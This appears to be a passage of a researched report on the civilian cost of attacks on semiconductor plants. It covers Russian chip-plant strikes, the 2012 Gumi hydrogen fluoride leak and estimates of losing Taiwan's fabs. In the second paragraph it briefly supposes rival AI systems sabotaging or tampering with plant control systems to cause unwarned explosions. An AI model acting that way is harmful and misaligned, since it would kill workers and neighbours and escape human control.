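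The warning is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two death tolls. Different numbers of missiles may have hit the two cities, and Bryansk's plant had two shifts on site. Gusev also had an interest in showing that the region's alert system worked, and his account blames the victims. His main claim is still plausible, because five deaths in the entire city is low for a daytime strike that wrecked part of a working factory.

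A twenty-minute warning can save a fab's workers but not its production, because a safe shutdown takes far longer and most unfinished wafers would have to stay where they were. Radar can detect a cruise missile, but sabotage or tampering with a plant's control systems might cause an explosion without any warning. If rival AI systems preferred such covert methods, estimates based on the Voronezh death toll would be too low.

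### Smoke but no reported toxic release

None of the reports on the three cities describes a release of toxic chemicals from a chip plant. In Voronezh, Russia's consumer safety regulator said its air monitoring had found no elevated concentrations of hazardous substances, according to Meduza. This evidence is useful but limited, because Meduza's report does not specify which substances the regulator measured, or where and when, and the regulator is part of a government that had reason to calm the public.

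The Bryansk governor warned of smoke from burning materials and advised people to spend less time outdoors and keep their windows closed. That is ordinary advice for a large fire. Smoke from burning plastics and insulation is harmful even when no stored chemicals escape.

These results may not apply to a large wafer fab, which uses toxic gases and acids daily. In Bryansk, several missiles hit the assembly workshop, and the Voronezh building may also have been an assembly plant. Packaging chips generally involves smaller amounts of dangerous gases than making wafers.

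### How long production stopped

The best evidence comes from the drone attacks before 2026, because Kremny EL, which supplies the armed forces, confirmed the damage and had little reason to exaggerate it. After an attack in October 2024, its parent group said that the energy supply had failed and production had stopped. Local officials had blamed the fire on falling debris from drones they had shot down, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *RF factory for production of military electronics "Kremniy El" stops*.

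The Insider's *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack* reports that six drones hit the plant again on 24 January 2025, 96 days after the October attack, and that its press service announced it had suspended operations. The plant must therefore have resumed at least some work by then. It was working again by March 2026, when the missiles hit during the change of shifts, and its workforce had grown by about 100 people since 2024.

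The January attack also damaged a warehouse of finished products. Losing finished chips affects customers sooner than damage to machines, because those chips would normally keep them supplied during repairs. In the earlier example of a brake controller factory with no other supplier, a warehouse fire that destroyed 20 days' worth of the chips on their way to the factory would have lengthened the stoppage from 130 days to 150.

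It is much less certain how long production stopped after the March 2026 missile strike. Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* reports that the partisan group ATESH, which passes information to Ukraine's military, said on 7 April that production was still stopped and repairs were under way. The group's photographs show structural damage near the workshops and a broken road, but not the condition of the machines inside.

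Even if ATESH is right, a four-week stoppage is weak evidence of how long the plant would stay closed. The Renesas building at Naka had not restarted after 28 days either, and its owner had far more outside help. The Ukrainian military site Defense Express wrote on 11 March that the plant was effectively destroyed and that even partial restoration would take years, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Partisans reveal the ruins of Putin's billion-ruble microchip plant*. That was one day after the strike, too early for anyone outside the plant to have inspected the equipment.

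The attack of 7 July gives some reason to doubt that forecast. Ukraine's General Staff announced another hit on Kremny EL and said it was still assessing the damage, according to the Ukrainian news agency UNN. Ukraine would have had little reason to attack a ruined plant, so its planners probably believed that Kremny EL had resumed some production or soon would. They may also have wanted to destroy repaired buildings or new machines.

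The acting governor of Russia's Bryansk region said that air defences had shot down 103 drones over the region in the preceding 24 hours. His statement, reported in РИА Новости's *Над Брянской областью за сутки уничтожили 103 украинских БПЛА* (2026), does not mention the plant.

Customers can plan around the repair schedule after a fire, as Renesas's did, but a plant repaired during a war may be damaged again. If repairs took 60 days and attacks came 120 days apart, the plant would work only half the time and lose unfinished wafers with every stoppage. Many customers would look for another supplier even while the plant was running.

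### Did Russian civilians run short of goods?

The reports on the strikes cover deaths, buildings and weapons, but not later deliveries to civilian manufacturers, so they don't show whether shortages followed. Even good data on Russian shops and factories would be hard to interpret, because sanctions and imports were changing the chip supply at the same time.

Imports can hide the loss of a domestic plant. A phone or washing machine assembled abroad arrives with its chips already inside, so a stoppage in Bryansk does not affect it. Russian manufacturers can also replace some domestic diodes with foreign ones, though sanctions make this harder and more expensive. Even a new Russian cruise missile contains parts from the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and several other places, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, cited by Frontliner. If sanctioned arms makers can get foreign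 chips, many civilian companies probably can too.

Sanctions can also cause shortages that look like the result of an attack. As an example with invented figures, suppose Russian factories need 100 million diodes of one type a year. A domestic plant makes 30 million, and imports supply the other 70 million. The table shows what happens if missiles stop the plant for a year.

| Change in imports | Total supply | Shortfall |
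|---|---|---|
| None | 70 million | 30% |
| Up 20%, as buyers turn to foreign suppliers | 84 million | 16% |
| Down 10%, because of tighter sanctions | 63 million | 37% |

An observer who saw only the total would underestimate the plant's importance in the second case and overestimate it in the third. To separate the causes, researchers would need to compare products that relied on the damaged plant with similar products that did not, but wartime secrecy makes this very difficult.

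The Russian government can also decide who bears the loss. If it gives the remaining chips to missile factories, civilian buyers will run short first, even if they used only a small part of the plant's output. But if the plant already sold nearly all its chips to the military, civilian buyers will lose few chips.

Sanctions also affect repairs. After the October 2024 attack, Dantsev said that the company was having trouble buying spare parts for its production equipment and energy systems. By contrast, other companies helped Renesas with repairs at Naka. Similar damage could therefore close a Russian plant for longer than a Japanese or Taiwanese plant that suppliers could still reach.

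### How far this applies to fabs that supply the world

Of the strikes' consequences, the danger to neighbours applies most directly to leading-edge plants. A missile that misses a chip plant by 250 metres does the same damage whether the plant makes old transistors or AI processors. Large fabs often stand in industrial parks rather than beside apartment buildings, which would reduce the damage to homes, but they employ more people and often have other factories nearby. The death toll would depend heavily on the time of day, how much warning people had and how far they were from a shelter.

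The lack of a worldwide shortage after the strikes on Russian plants is almost no evidence of what would follow an attack on a major foundry. Renesas supplied carmakers on several continents, many of which had to plan for missing chips after the Naka fire. Kremny EL sells largely to a domestic military market, and many countries had already sanctioned the Voronezh plant. Foreign manufacturers had therefore mostly stopped depending on such plants before the missiles hit them.

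Either a mature-node plant or a leading-edge fab could take longer to repair. Old machines are often simpler, and a plant can sometimes keep them running with parts from other old machines. A leading-edge fab has far more equipment that only one or two companies can replace, but it also has richer customers and governments that would pay for a rapid recovery. That advantage would disappear if the attacks continued, because foreign engineers would be unlikely to work for months at a plant that might be hit again.

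## Toxic chemicals at chip plants: the Gumi hydrogen fluoride leak of 2012

The reports on the Russian missile strikes described no toxic release, but fabs and their suppliers hold chemicals that could hurt people outside their plants. On 27 September 2012, a chemical plant in Gumi, South Korea, accidentally leaked hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch silicon. Five workers died, and more than 12,000 people sought treatment.

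### Hazardous substances in a fab

Fabs use acids to clean and etch wafers, solvents to apply and remove the light-sensitive coating, and gases to build up thin films. By volume, most of these are ordinary industrial chemicals. NIST's *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment Modernization and Expansion of Existing Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities* cites a 1994 survey of 20 plants, in which five substances made up 95% of the listed hazardous air pollutants in use: hydrochloric acid, hydrogen fluoride, methanol, xylene and glycol ethers. Hydrochloric acid alone accounted for nearly two-thirds. Fabs have since stopped using some of the solvents. They also use smaller amounts of special gases. Some, such as arsine, are poisonous at very low concentrations, and others, such as silane, can catch fire on contact with air.

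Many of these substances irritate the eyes and airways, and some solvents cause headaches, dizziness or unconsciousness. Hydrogen fluoride is more dangerous than most acids because it passes through the skin and damages the tissue underneath. Fluoride also binds calcium in the body and disturbs the balance of salts that keeps the heart beating regularly, so a heavy exposure can kill. Small amounts of the gas dissolve in the moisture of the nose and throat and mainly irritate them, but large amounts reach the lungs, which may fill with fluid. Lim and Lee write in *Health Care Plan for Hydrogen Fluoride Spill, Gumi, Korea* that symptoms appear within three days at the latest.

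### How fabs limit a release

Fabs keep many dangerous gases in small containers inside ventilated cabinets, so one leak can release only a limited amount. Detectors sound an alarm and shut equipment down. Scrubbers wash acids out of the exhaust with water, and other devices burn off solvents. SIA's *The U.S. Semiconductor Industry's Environment, Health, and Safety Practices* (2024), a fact sheet from the US chipmakers' trade association, adds that modern production machines are sealed and automated, and that some chemical pipes are double-walled.

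The industry's equipment guideline allows a machine in normal operation to raise a chemical's concentration in the surrounding air by no more than 1% of its workplace exposure limit. During a breakdown or maintenance, the concentration where a worker breathes must stay below 25% of that limit.

These measures seem to work well in daily production. SIA cites government figures showing 1.1 injuries or illnesses per 100 workers in the US chip industry in 2022, compared with 3.2 in all manufacturing. In 2020 US regulators found no fab that counted as a major source of hazardous air pollutants, meaning one that could emit 10 tons of a single pollutant or 25 tons of several in a year. But both findings are about routine operation, and rare disasters hardly affect an average injury rate.

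The guideline also assumes that a machine fails inside a working building. A missile or large explosion could break many containers at once and destroy the alarms and exhaust systems. Small containers would still help, because they limit the amount of chemicals near any one point.

### The leak and the evacuation

The Gumi plant belonged to Hube Global, which supplied raw materials to electronics makers and several other industries. It stood in an industrial zone intended for high-tech firms. When too few of them came, officials relaxed the rules, and the plant opened in 2008, according to Chemistry World. People lived within two kilometres of it.

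The leak began at about 3:40 p.m. and released an estimated 8 to 12 tons of almost pure hydrogen fluoride. The wind carried the gas over neighbouring factories and villages. *Acute Symptoms after a Community Hydrogen Fluoride Spill* (Na, Woo and colleagues, 2013) is the source for most of the times in the table.

| Time after the leak began | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 10 minutes | First evacuation notice goes to residents within 1.5 km |
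| 4 hours 40 minutes | City orders all residents within 1.3 km to leave |
| About 8 hours | Leak stops; first air measurement at the site finds 1 part per million |
| About 13 hours | Second measurement finds no hydrogen fluoride |
| 1 day | Evacuated villagers return home |
| 8 days | Doctors select patients for fluoride tests |
| 11 days | National government declares a special disaster zone |
| About 6 months | Workers treat the farmland with lime |

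By the time anyone measured the air, most of the gas had dispersed, so nobody knows what concentrations the villagers breathed. A faster response is possible. When an oil company in Texas released about 24 tons of hydrogen fluoride in 1987, 3,000 people living within 800 metres left within 20 minutes, according to Na and colleagues.

The villagers' early return caused lasting anger. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Koreans worry about safety after toxic factory leak*, one resident said that the local government had declared the area safe after a day, and that relatives then came to stay for a national holiday. Officials evacuated the villages again about a week and a half after the leak. About 300 people were still living in community centres more than six weeks after the accident.

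The measurements suggest that the air was already clean when the villagers first went home, but fluoride remained on the plants. The hospital that Na and colleagues studied admitted two people who had eaten contaminated crops, one of them with a chemical burn on her lip. The official advice that people could live there but not eat the fruit was therefore more reasonable than one farmer thought.

### Firefighters and hospital staff

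The first firefighters arrived in ordinary protective clothing, which does not keep out hydrogen fluoride. Neither the city nor the plant had slaked lime to neutralise the acid, and crews did not use any until the next day, according to Chemistry World.

Cho, Woo and colleagues (2013), in *Acute Symptoms in Firefighters who Participated in Collection Work*, examined 348 firefighters, police officers and other emergency workers. Only 132 of them, all firefighters, wore breathing apparatus with its own air supply. Another 205 (59%) wore a simple mask or no mask. Coughing and other chest symptoms affected 11% of those who worked at the site for less than an hour and 38% of those who stayed for more than ten hours. The comparison is imperfect because the people with the best equipment tended to work closest to the leak.

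One of Gumi's two main university hospitals had 20 emergency beds. In the first eight hours it received eight seriously injured people from the leak, two of whom died. Another 167 patients came during the next 24 hours. *Lessons learned from reviewing a hospital's disaster response* (2021) found that the hospital had brought in no extra staff, beds, protective clothing or supplies of the calcium compound used to treat fluoride injuries. It also had no area for washing contaminated patients. At the busiest time each doctor saw nearly five patients an hour, about twice the recommended number.

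South Korea later tightened its chemical safety rules and created a National Institute of Chemical Safety. An attack that injured people in several places at once could overwhelm even a well-prepared hospital.

### How many people the gas injured

By 21 October, 6,982 people had gone to hospitals and doctors' surgeries with symptoms they blamed on the leak, and another 5,261 had visited a temporary clinic. Far fewer than the total of 12,243 had serious injuries. Na and colleagues reviewed the records of 1,890 outpatients at the university hospital, 91% of whom had first come on the fourth day or later. Their most common main complaints were a sore throat, a headache and a cough.

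Shortness of breath was the main complaint of 27% of patients who came in the first three days, but only 3.5% of those who came later. Visits peaked on the twelfth day, although symptoms of fluoride exposure rarely take that long to appear. Na and colleagues suspect that some late patients simply had colds, which are common in early autumn, and that others came because of alarming news and distrust of the government. The hospital admitted 12 patients after the leak. Eleven went home within a week and the twelfth after about ten days. The leak therefore probably seriously injured dozens of people.

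Laboratory tests came too late to settle the matter. Fluoride in the blood has a half-life of two to nine hours, so even at the slowest rate, only about one two-millionth of the original amount would remain after eight days. The normal urine results from 66 patients therefore showed that they were no longer inhaling much fluoride, but gave almost no information about their exposure on the first day.

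### Health after seven months

*Psychological effects of a disastrous hydrogen fluoride spillage on the local community* (2017) is the longest follow-up of residents. Yoo, Yoon and colleagues interviewed 1,359 residents, workers, pupils and teachers from the area in the months after the leak and later sent them a second questionnaire, which 711 returned.

About seven months after the leak, 127 of the 711 people, or 18%, still had irritated eyes, throats or airways. The share was 36% among people with the highest estimated exposure and 2% among those with the lowest. Symptoms were most persistent among older people, affecting about three-quarters of those aged 70 or over. Distress about the event had eased, but average anxiety had risen slightly. Anxiety remained in the normal range for 94% of respondents, while the number with extreme anxiety grew from 6 to 16.

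The link between exposure and symptoms looks strong, but the way the data were collected may have exaggerated it. The researchers estimated exposure from people's own accounts, and those who still felt ill may have remembered the gas as thicker than it was. People with symptoms also had more reason to return the questionnaire, and only 83 of the 220 local residents did so. A study in Texas makes lasting irritation more believable, since 30–40% of the most exposed people there still reported eye or breathing problems after two years, but it also relied on people's memories.

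Lim and Lee did not expect the leak to cause the bone disease that fluoride can cause, because the disease usually takes about a decade of exposure to develop. Severe burns or lung injuries can still leave permanent damage.

### Why most fab accidents are smaller

The Gumi plant made hydrogen fluoride and handled it by the tanker load, whereas a fab uses it in a diluted form that gives off much less gas. In January 2013, a pipe at Samsung's fab in Hwaseong, south of Seoul, leaked diluted hydrofluoric acid, which is hydrogen fluoride dissolved in water. *1 killed, 4 injured in chemical leak at Samsung microchip plant* (Yi, 2013) reports that investigators put the amount at 10 litres. This is about 10 kg, so the Gumi leak was at least 800 times as large. A large fab may hold far more acid than leaked at Hwaseong, but the Gumi leak is a better guide to accidents at chemical suppliers than at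 fabs.

The leak at Hwaseong killed one repair worker and injured four others, all of whom the plant had called in to stop it, according to Inquirer News' *Deadly chemical leak at Samsung plant in S. Korea* (2013). Samsung estimated the leak at two or three litres and said the plant had contained it. Police found that acid had escaped the building and might have affected residents, according to The Next Web's *Police report on fatal Samsung plant gas leak* (2013). Samsung took 15 hours to notify the authorities, so any neighbours at risk would have had no warning.

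Diluted acid injured three more outside contractors at the same site in May 2013, Engadget reported. Official statistics may count such injuries under the contractor's industry instead of the chipmaker's, which would make fabs look safer than they are.

Fab accidents can affect larger groups. In 2013, 65 people had health evaluations after nitrogen trifluoride, a toxic gas, leaked at an Intel site in Arizona, according to *Northpark Chemical Risks* (2025), a paper from the environmental advocacy group CPEO. Some of the 65 may have been unharmed.

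Accidents at suppliers more often affect people living nearby. After a hydrofluoric acid leak at a South Korean maker of semiconductor chemicals, 19 people sued over headaches and breathing problems. The courts awarded them 7 million won (roughly $6,000) each, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court*.

### A damaged ammonia tank in Ukraine

War can cause a similar release. At about 4:30 a.m. on 21 March 2022, an airstrike damaged an ammonia tank at the Sumykhimprom chemical plant on the edge of Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which had alleged two days earlier that Ukrainian nationalists were planning to stage a chemical attack there. Ukrainian officials reported contamination within 2.5 km, an area that included two villages. The wind blew the gas away from the city, which had about a quarter of a million people before the war.

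Ammonia irritates the eyes and lungs and can kill at high concentrations. Fabs use it too, but fertiliser producers such as Sumykhimprom need much more. The reported radius was also an early estimate of the affected area, not a measurement of where the air was dangerous. Even so, the incident shows how much the number of victims can depend on the weather.

Residents of a city under attack may also be unable to evacuate the way the people of Gumi did. Roads may be unsafe, and an air-raid alert sends people to shelters even though a gas leak might require them to leave the area. Firefighters have to consider the risk of another strike before they approach the plant.

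### Does the process node matter?

A fab's process node is a poor guide to the danger for its neighbours, since the chemicals used are largely the same across nodes. NIST assessed modernisation and expansion projects at existing US fabs together because most use similar technologies and have similar environmental effects. Its assessment dealt mainly with normal operation, so it is only indirect evidence about attacks.

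A plant's size probably matters more than its node. Leading-edge wafers go through more steps than mature ones, and the newest fabs are very large, so these fabs tend to use more chemicals. They also have newer safety equipment and more automation, which keeps workers away from the chemicals. An older mature fab may hold smaller quantities of chemicals but have more manual work and older pipes. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of accident rates by node.

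A plant's surroundings can matter more than all of this. In Bryansk, damaged homes stood about 150 metres from a mature-node plant. A leading-edge fab surrounded by open land could hold more chemicals and still endanger fewer residents, though thousands of people may work on the site. There are more mature-node fabs, so more communities live near one.

### Local harm and worldwide losses

The toxic harm from the Gumi leak stayed within a few kilometres of the plant. Gas withered crops on 212 hectares, and about 3,200 farm animals showed symptoms such as heavy drooling, according to The Korea Times (2012). *Characteristics of fluoride in pore-water at accidental hydrofluoric acid spillage site* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2015) also gives 212 hectares, while The Christian Science Monitor gives 122. Government investigators estimated losses of 9.27 billion won for crops and 17.7 billion won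 for nearby factories, or about $24 million in total. In March 2013 the city confirmed a compensation fund of 55.4 billion won, about twice the estimated losses.

In 2021, a chip shortage kept carmakers from building vehicles worth about $240 billion, 10,000 times the first estimate of losses at Gumi. This comparison leaves out the five deaths at Gumi, which matter more than the crops. Economic losses are a poor measure of danger to life, since the Renesas fire did far more economic damage than the Gumi leak but injured nobody.

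A toxic release can also prolong a chip shortage by keeping people away from undamaged plants. The leak affected about 80 companies around the Hube Global plant, which was still idle six weeks later, according to Chemistry World. If several fabs stood that close together, an evacuation could halt production at all of them, and restarting them could take weeks.

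## Losing Taiwan's chip plants: estimates of the civilian cost

Taiwan's chip plants are close together in a few science parks. They make most of the world's leading-edge processors and nearly a third of its less advanced chips, so a war, a blockade or an attack on the plants could cut off both at once. Published estimates of the cost range from $500 billion to more than $10 trillion. Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The highest includes the cost of a war between the United States and China as well as the cost of the missing chips.

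### Taiwan's share of leading-edge and mature production

Losing Taiwan's plants would cut the world's supply of the most advanced processors by 62% and of less advanced chips by 31%, according to Bloomberg Economics (2026), which used 2024 capacity data. Many accounts give a much higher share for advanced chips. *Taiwan—The Silicon Island* (Jones and Krulikowski, 2024) and the Washington think tank ITIF (2025) both put it at 92%. That figure comes from a 2021 industry report on nodes below 10 nm, and companies have since opened advanced plants in other countries.

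The OECD has newer data from September 2025. The table gives fabs' monthly capacity in millions of wafers, converted to the 8-inch size common in older fabs.

| Type of chip | Taiwan | Largest other producers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processors (below 20 nm) | 1.55 | United States 0.84; China 0.39 |
| Mature processors and microcontrollers | 2.48 | China 4.23; Japan 1.24 |
| Analog chips | 2.09 | China 3.64; United States 1.90 |
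| Power chips and discretes | 2.42 | China 6.28; Japan 1.60 |
| Specialty memory | 1.18 | China 0.92; United States 0.67 |

Many fabs can make several types of chip and appear in several rows, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The "advanced" row also includes 14 and 16 nm lines, which are not leading-edge. Even so, Taiwan is the largest producer of advanced processors in the data and the second largest of every common type of mature chip.

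Advanced production is also concentrated in fewer plants. The OECD counts 48 fabs worldwide that can make advanced processors, and nearly all of them make nothing else. It counts 244 for mature processors, 345 for analog chips and 475 for power chips.

Taiwan matters more to companies without their own fabs. It had about 44% of the world's foundry capacity in 2024, according to the market research firm TrendForce, and China had 28%. China's share of mature foundry capacity was 33% that year, and TrendForce expected it to reach 45% by 2027. The world's dependence on Taiwan for mature chips is therefore falling, mainly because buyers are coming to depend on China instead.

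### One earthquake, two kinds of fab

Taiwan's government created the science parks to bring chip companies together and give them infrastructure and skilled workers. In Tainan, in southern Taiwan, TSMC has an 8-inch fab and two 12-inch fabs that make a wide range of chips, according to TrendForce. One of the 12-inch fabs, Fab 18, is a centre of 3 nm production.

Leading-edge and mature-node fabs in the same area rely on the same regional electricity and water supplies and on many of the same suppliers. Jones and Krulikowski write that a large fab can draw 100 megawatts of power and that processing one 12-inch wafer takes about 2,200 gallons (8,300 litres) of water. Taiwan also must import much of what its fabs consume, including helium. A long power cut or a halt to imports would therefore stop both kinds of production.

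A magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025 was a mild test of disruption to Taiwan's chip plants. Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* lists Fab 18, Fab 14 and an 8-inch fab among the affected plants. TrendForce describes Fab 14 as an older plant for mature nodes, while Tom's Hardware says it makes 4 and 5 nm chips. Either way, the earthquake affected both leading-edge and mature-node production, because 8-inch fabs make only mature chips.

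The earthquake's damage was small compared with TSMC's total output. Tom's Hardware put it at up to 20,000 wafers, about half a day's production. Taiwanese press reports cited by TrendForce gave higher estimates of over 30,000 wafers ruined at Fab 14 and at least 25,000 damaged at a newer plant, which together would be about a day and a half of production. They also estimated that the earthquake had affected around half of Fab 14's equipment and 30–40% of the newer plant's.

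TSMC (2025) reported no structural damage from the earthquake but said it had to scrap "a certain number" of wafers. Its annual report puts that quarter's earthquake losses at NT$5.3 billion after insurance, less than 2% of one month's revenue. The earthquake shows that one event can damage both leading-edge and mature-node fabs. Because TSMC's water and power supplies kept working, it does not show how losing those shared services would affect them.

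### Estimates of the missing chips alone

An attack limited to the fabs would not necessarily bring a blockade or a trade war, so the most relevant estimates count only the missing chips. In the oldest, the US chipmakers' trade association estimated that a year without Taiwan's chips would cost Taiwanese companies $42 billion in revenue and electronics makers up to $500 billion (Taipei Times, 2021). The second figure is 12 times the first, close to the ratio of ten in Elliott and Jackson's example. Both figures are now out of date, because TSMC alone had sales of $33.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025 (Focus Taiwan).

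In 2022 the same association paid the consulting firm McKinsey for a confidential study of what would happen if companies couldn't get chips from Taiwan. Mickle reported the results in 2026 in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. US output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and China's by 16%, or $2.8 trillion. McKinsey also concluded that about $10 trillion of the world's economic output depended on Taiwan's chips.

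McKinsey's estimated losses are surprisingly large. Bloomberg Economics expects a full war over Taiwan to reduce US output by only 6.6% and Chinese output by 11%, even though its estimate includes the collapse of trade between the two countries. McKinsey's method isn't public, so outsiders can't check which products it assumed would stop being made. The chip industry stood to gain from government subsidies when its association commissioned the study, which is a reason for caution. But the association kept the results private, so it probably didn't commission the study for publicity.

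A third estimate, from a 2023 working paper by staff at the US International Trade Commission, covers how a major disruption to the chip trade between the United States and Taiwan would affect prices. According to ITIF, the staff found that 44.2% of US imports of logic chips (processors and similar chips) come from Taiwan. Losing this supply would raise the price US manufacturers pay for such chips by 59%. US fabs could increase output by 5% at most, because they have little spare capacity and new plants take years to build.

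The 59% price increase seems mild for the loss of nearly half of all imports. If it applied to all $500 of chips in an average car, the car would cost about $295 more to build, or roughly 1% of a $25,000 price. Like any long-run estimate, it leaves out the cars that manufacturers can't finish because one chip is missing.

Elliott and Jackson quote an analogy by the economist Larry Summers about the same mistake. Very little of a modern economy would work without electricity, but because electricity is only about 4% of the economy, an economist might conclude that losing 80% of it would reduce output by at most about 3%. Similar reasoning would make the loss of TSMC's fabs seem trivial, because the company's sales are about 0.1% of world output.

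### What a blockade or a war adds

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* separates the cost of missing chips from other losses most clearly. The research firm considered a Chinese blockade in 2022 that stopped all of Taiwan's trade, and found well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk:

- up to $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue of companies that need Taiwanese chips
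- about $565 billion of other trade with Taiwan
- more than $270 billion of China's trade, as banks became less willing to finance it

The missing chips thus account for about two-thirds of the total. To calculate this loss, Rhodium assumed that each industry would lose revenue in proportion to the share of its chips that come from TSMC. If TSMC makes 70% of the main chips in smartphones, 70% of smartphone revenue is at risk. Elliott and Jackson's model uses nearly the same rule.

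Rhodium's figures count lost revenue, which differs from lost economic output because a phone maker's revenue includes the cost of parts that other companies made. The firm left out the effects of war and sanctions, as well as knock-on effects on businesses such as delivery services that depend on phones and computers. It regarded its total as a minimum, though the method could overstate the loss where companies have chips in stock or can switch suppliers.

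Bloomberg Economics estimates that a blockade would cause a much larger loss, 5.3% of world output in the first year, or about $5.9 trillion. It assumed that production of advanced electronics would fall by 60% and that production of cars, home electronics and other goods using older chips would fall by 30%. It then used data on trade between industries to estimate the effects on suppliers, such as lower metal output when carmakers need less steel. The scenario also includes 50% tariffs between the United States and China and a shock to financial markets.

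Industries that buy chips account for almost $6 trillion of world output, according to Bloomberg Economics. If they all lost 30% of their production, the loss would be about $1.8 trillion, and if they all lost 60%, about $3.5 trillion. By this rough calculation, the part of the $5.9 trillion that comes directly from factories without chips must lie between these two figures. The remaining $2.4–4.1 trillion comes from suppliers, tariffs and financial markets. An attack on the fabs alone would still hurt suppliers and probably investors, but it would not necessarily lead to the tariffs.

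The Institute for Economics & Peace estimates on its website, Vision of Humanity, that a blockade would cost only $2.7 trillion, or 2.8% of world output. Yet it expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by nearly 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's estimate. Bloomberg's figure looks low for a year-long blockade. The chip industry alone produces 13–15% of the island's output, according to Jones and Krulikowski, and Taiwan would also lose its other exports and most of its imported fuel.

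Bloomberg's war scenario is the source of the $10.6 trillion figure, or 9.6% of world output. It includes several losses that do not come from Taiwan's fabs:

- China stops exporting its own chips, which removes another 32% of the world's mature capacity.
- Trade between the United States and China ends completely.
- Fighting disrupts ports in China, Japan, South Korea and South-East Asia.
- Financial markets suffer a shock similar to the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

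In this scenario, goods that use older chips lose 65% of their production outside China. Taiwan's plants account for less than half of that loss, since they make 31% of such chips. The $10.6 trillion estimate therefore overstates the cost of losing the plants several times over. In some respects, though, it may be too low for a war, because it leaves out bans on Chinese minerals and magnets and assumes no crash in AI shares.

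| Estimate | Scenario | Headline figure | Part due directly to missing chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chip industry, in Taipei Times | A year without Taiwan's chips | Up to $500 billion in electronics makers' losses | All |
| McKinsey, in Mickle | No chips from Taiwan | 11% of US output, 16% of China's | Probably all, including knock-on effects |
| US trade commission staff, in ITIF | Major disruption of US–Taiwan chip trade | 59% higher US chip prices | All, but only as a price |
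| Rhodium Group | Blockade | Over $2 trillion of activity at risk | Up to $1.6 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade for a year | About $5.9 trillion | $1.8–3.5 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics | War for a year | $10.6 trillion | Mixed with the loss of Chinese chips |

Falling share prices would also affect civilians. TSMC's ten largest customers have a combined market value of $14 trillion, according to Bloomberg Economics, so a 30% fall would take about $4 trillion from pension funds and other investors. That would be a loss of wealth, so it should not be added to the lost output.

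### Two cases: only the leading-edge fabs, or all of them

None of these estimates considers an attack that stops only the leading-edge fabs. Elliott and Jackson's bound offers a way to compare that case with the loss of all Taiwan's fabs. It multiplies the missing share of an input by the yearly value of the final goods that need it.

The calculation uses Bloomberg's shares for Taiwan, 62% of leading-edge processors and 31% of other chips, and Elliott and Jackson's figure of $5 trillion for all goods that depend on chips. It assumes a plausible value of $1.5 trillion for goods that can't work without a leading-edge processor, mainly phones, computers and servers. All these goods also need mature chips. The calculation also assumes that the plants stop for a year and that nobody has chips in stock or finds another supplier.

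If only the leading-edge fabs stop, the loss is at most 62% of $1.5 trillion, or $930 billion. If all the fabs stop, the other $3.5 trillion of goods also lose 31% of their production, adding about $1.1 trillion for a total of $2.0 trillion. Phones and computers do not lose another 31%, because the scarcest part already limits how many a factory can finish.

The split between the two groups of goods is the weakest assumption, so the table shows results for different splits. It also shows the effect of losing only the mature fabs.

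| Goods that need a leading-edge processor | Only leading-edge fabs lost | Only mature fabs lost | All fabs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $0.62 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $1.86 trillion |
| $1.5 trillion | $0.93 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $2.02 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1.24 trillion | $1.55 trillion | $2.17 trillion |

Under these assumptions, losing only the mature fabs costs more than losing only the leading-edge ones. Taiwan has a much smaller share of the mature market, but all $5 trillion of goods need mature chips. Losing the leading-edge fabs would cost more only if goods worth more than half of that $5 trillion needed a leading-edge processor.

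The result is striking because mature fabs earn so little. United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), Taiwan's main mature-node foundry, had 4.35% of world foundry revenue in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan, while TSMC had about 70%. Damage to UMC could seriously harm civilians, even though an attacker trying to hold back a rival's AI would have little reason to target it.

The $2.0 trillion total is higher than Rhodium's estimate for missing chips and within the range calculated from Bloomberg's blockade scenario. These comparisons support the total only weakly, because all three calculations assume that production falls in proportion to the supply of chips. The loss would be far larger if every type of product stopped completely for lack of some Taiwanese part. Bloomberg Economics estimates that its war scenario would then cost more than 15% of world output.

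### Which products would stop

Averages don't show the large differences between products. The estimates below for phones and personal computers come from Bloomberg's analysts, while those for servers, pumps and relays are inferred from where their chips are made.

| Product | Only leading-edge fabs lost | All fabs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Phones | Sales fall by up to 80% | About the same |
| Personal computers | Revenue falls by 30–40% | About the same |
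| AI servers | Most production stops | Most production stops |
| Cars | Most models continue; some lack a driver-assistance computer | 18–35% fewer |
| Infusion pumps and grid relays | Production continues | About 31% fewer on average, but some models stop completely |

Phones would be the hardest-hit consumer good. Apple could lose more than 90% of its iPhone sales because only Taiwan makes their advanced processors in volume. Samsung makes about a third of its phone processors itself, and Huawei has a largely separate Chinese supply chain. Personal computers would be less affected because Intel, which has its own fabs, has more than 70% of the market for their processors.

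People could keep using their old phones and laptops for a while, but a year of very low production would be harder to bear. If people normally keep a phone for four years, about a quarter of users need a new one each year. With 80% fewer phones for sale, about a fifth of users would have to keep a worn-out phone, buy a used one or go without. Those who could not afford the higher prices would have the most trouble, especially if they needed a phone for banking or work.

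Estimates of lost car production vary because the sources measure different things. Taiwan supplies about 18% of the chips that carmakers use, according to Bloomberg Economics, while Rhodium cites an estimate that TSMC makes 35% of the world's car microcontrollers. If production fell by these shares from the 88 million vehicles built in 2019, the loss would be 16 to 31 million a year. Even the lower figure is well above the 9.5 million that the industry lost to the chip shortage in 2021. The microcontroller share may be the better guide, because a factory can't finish a car without microcontrollers.

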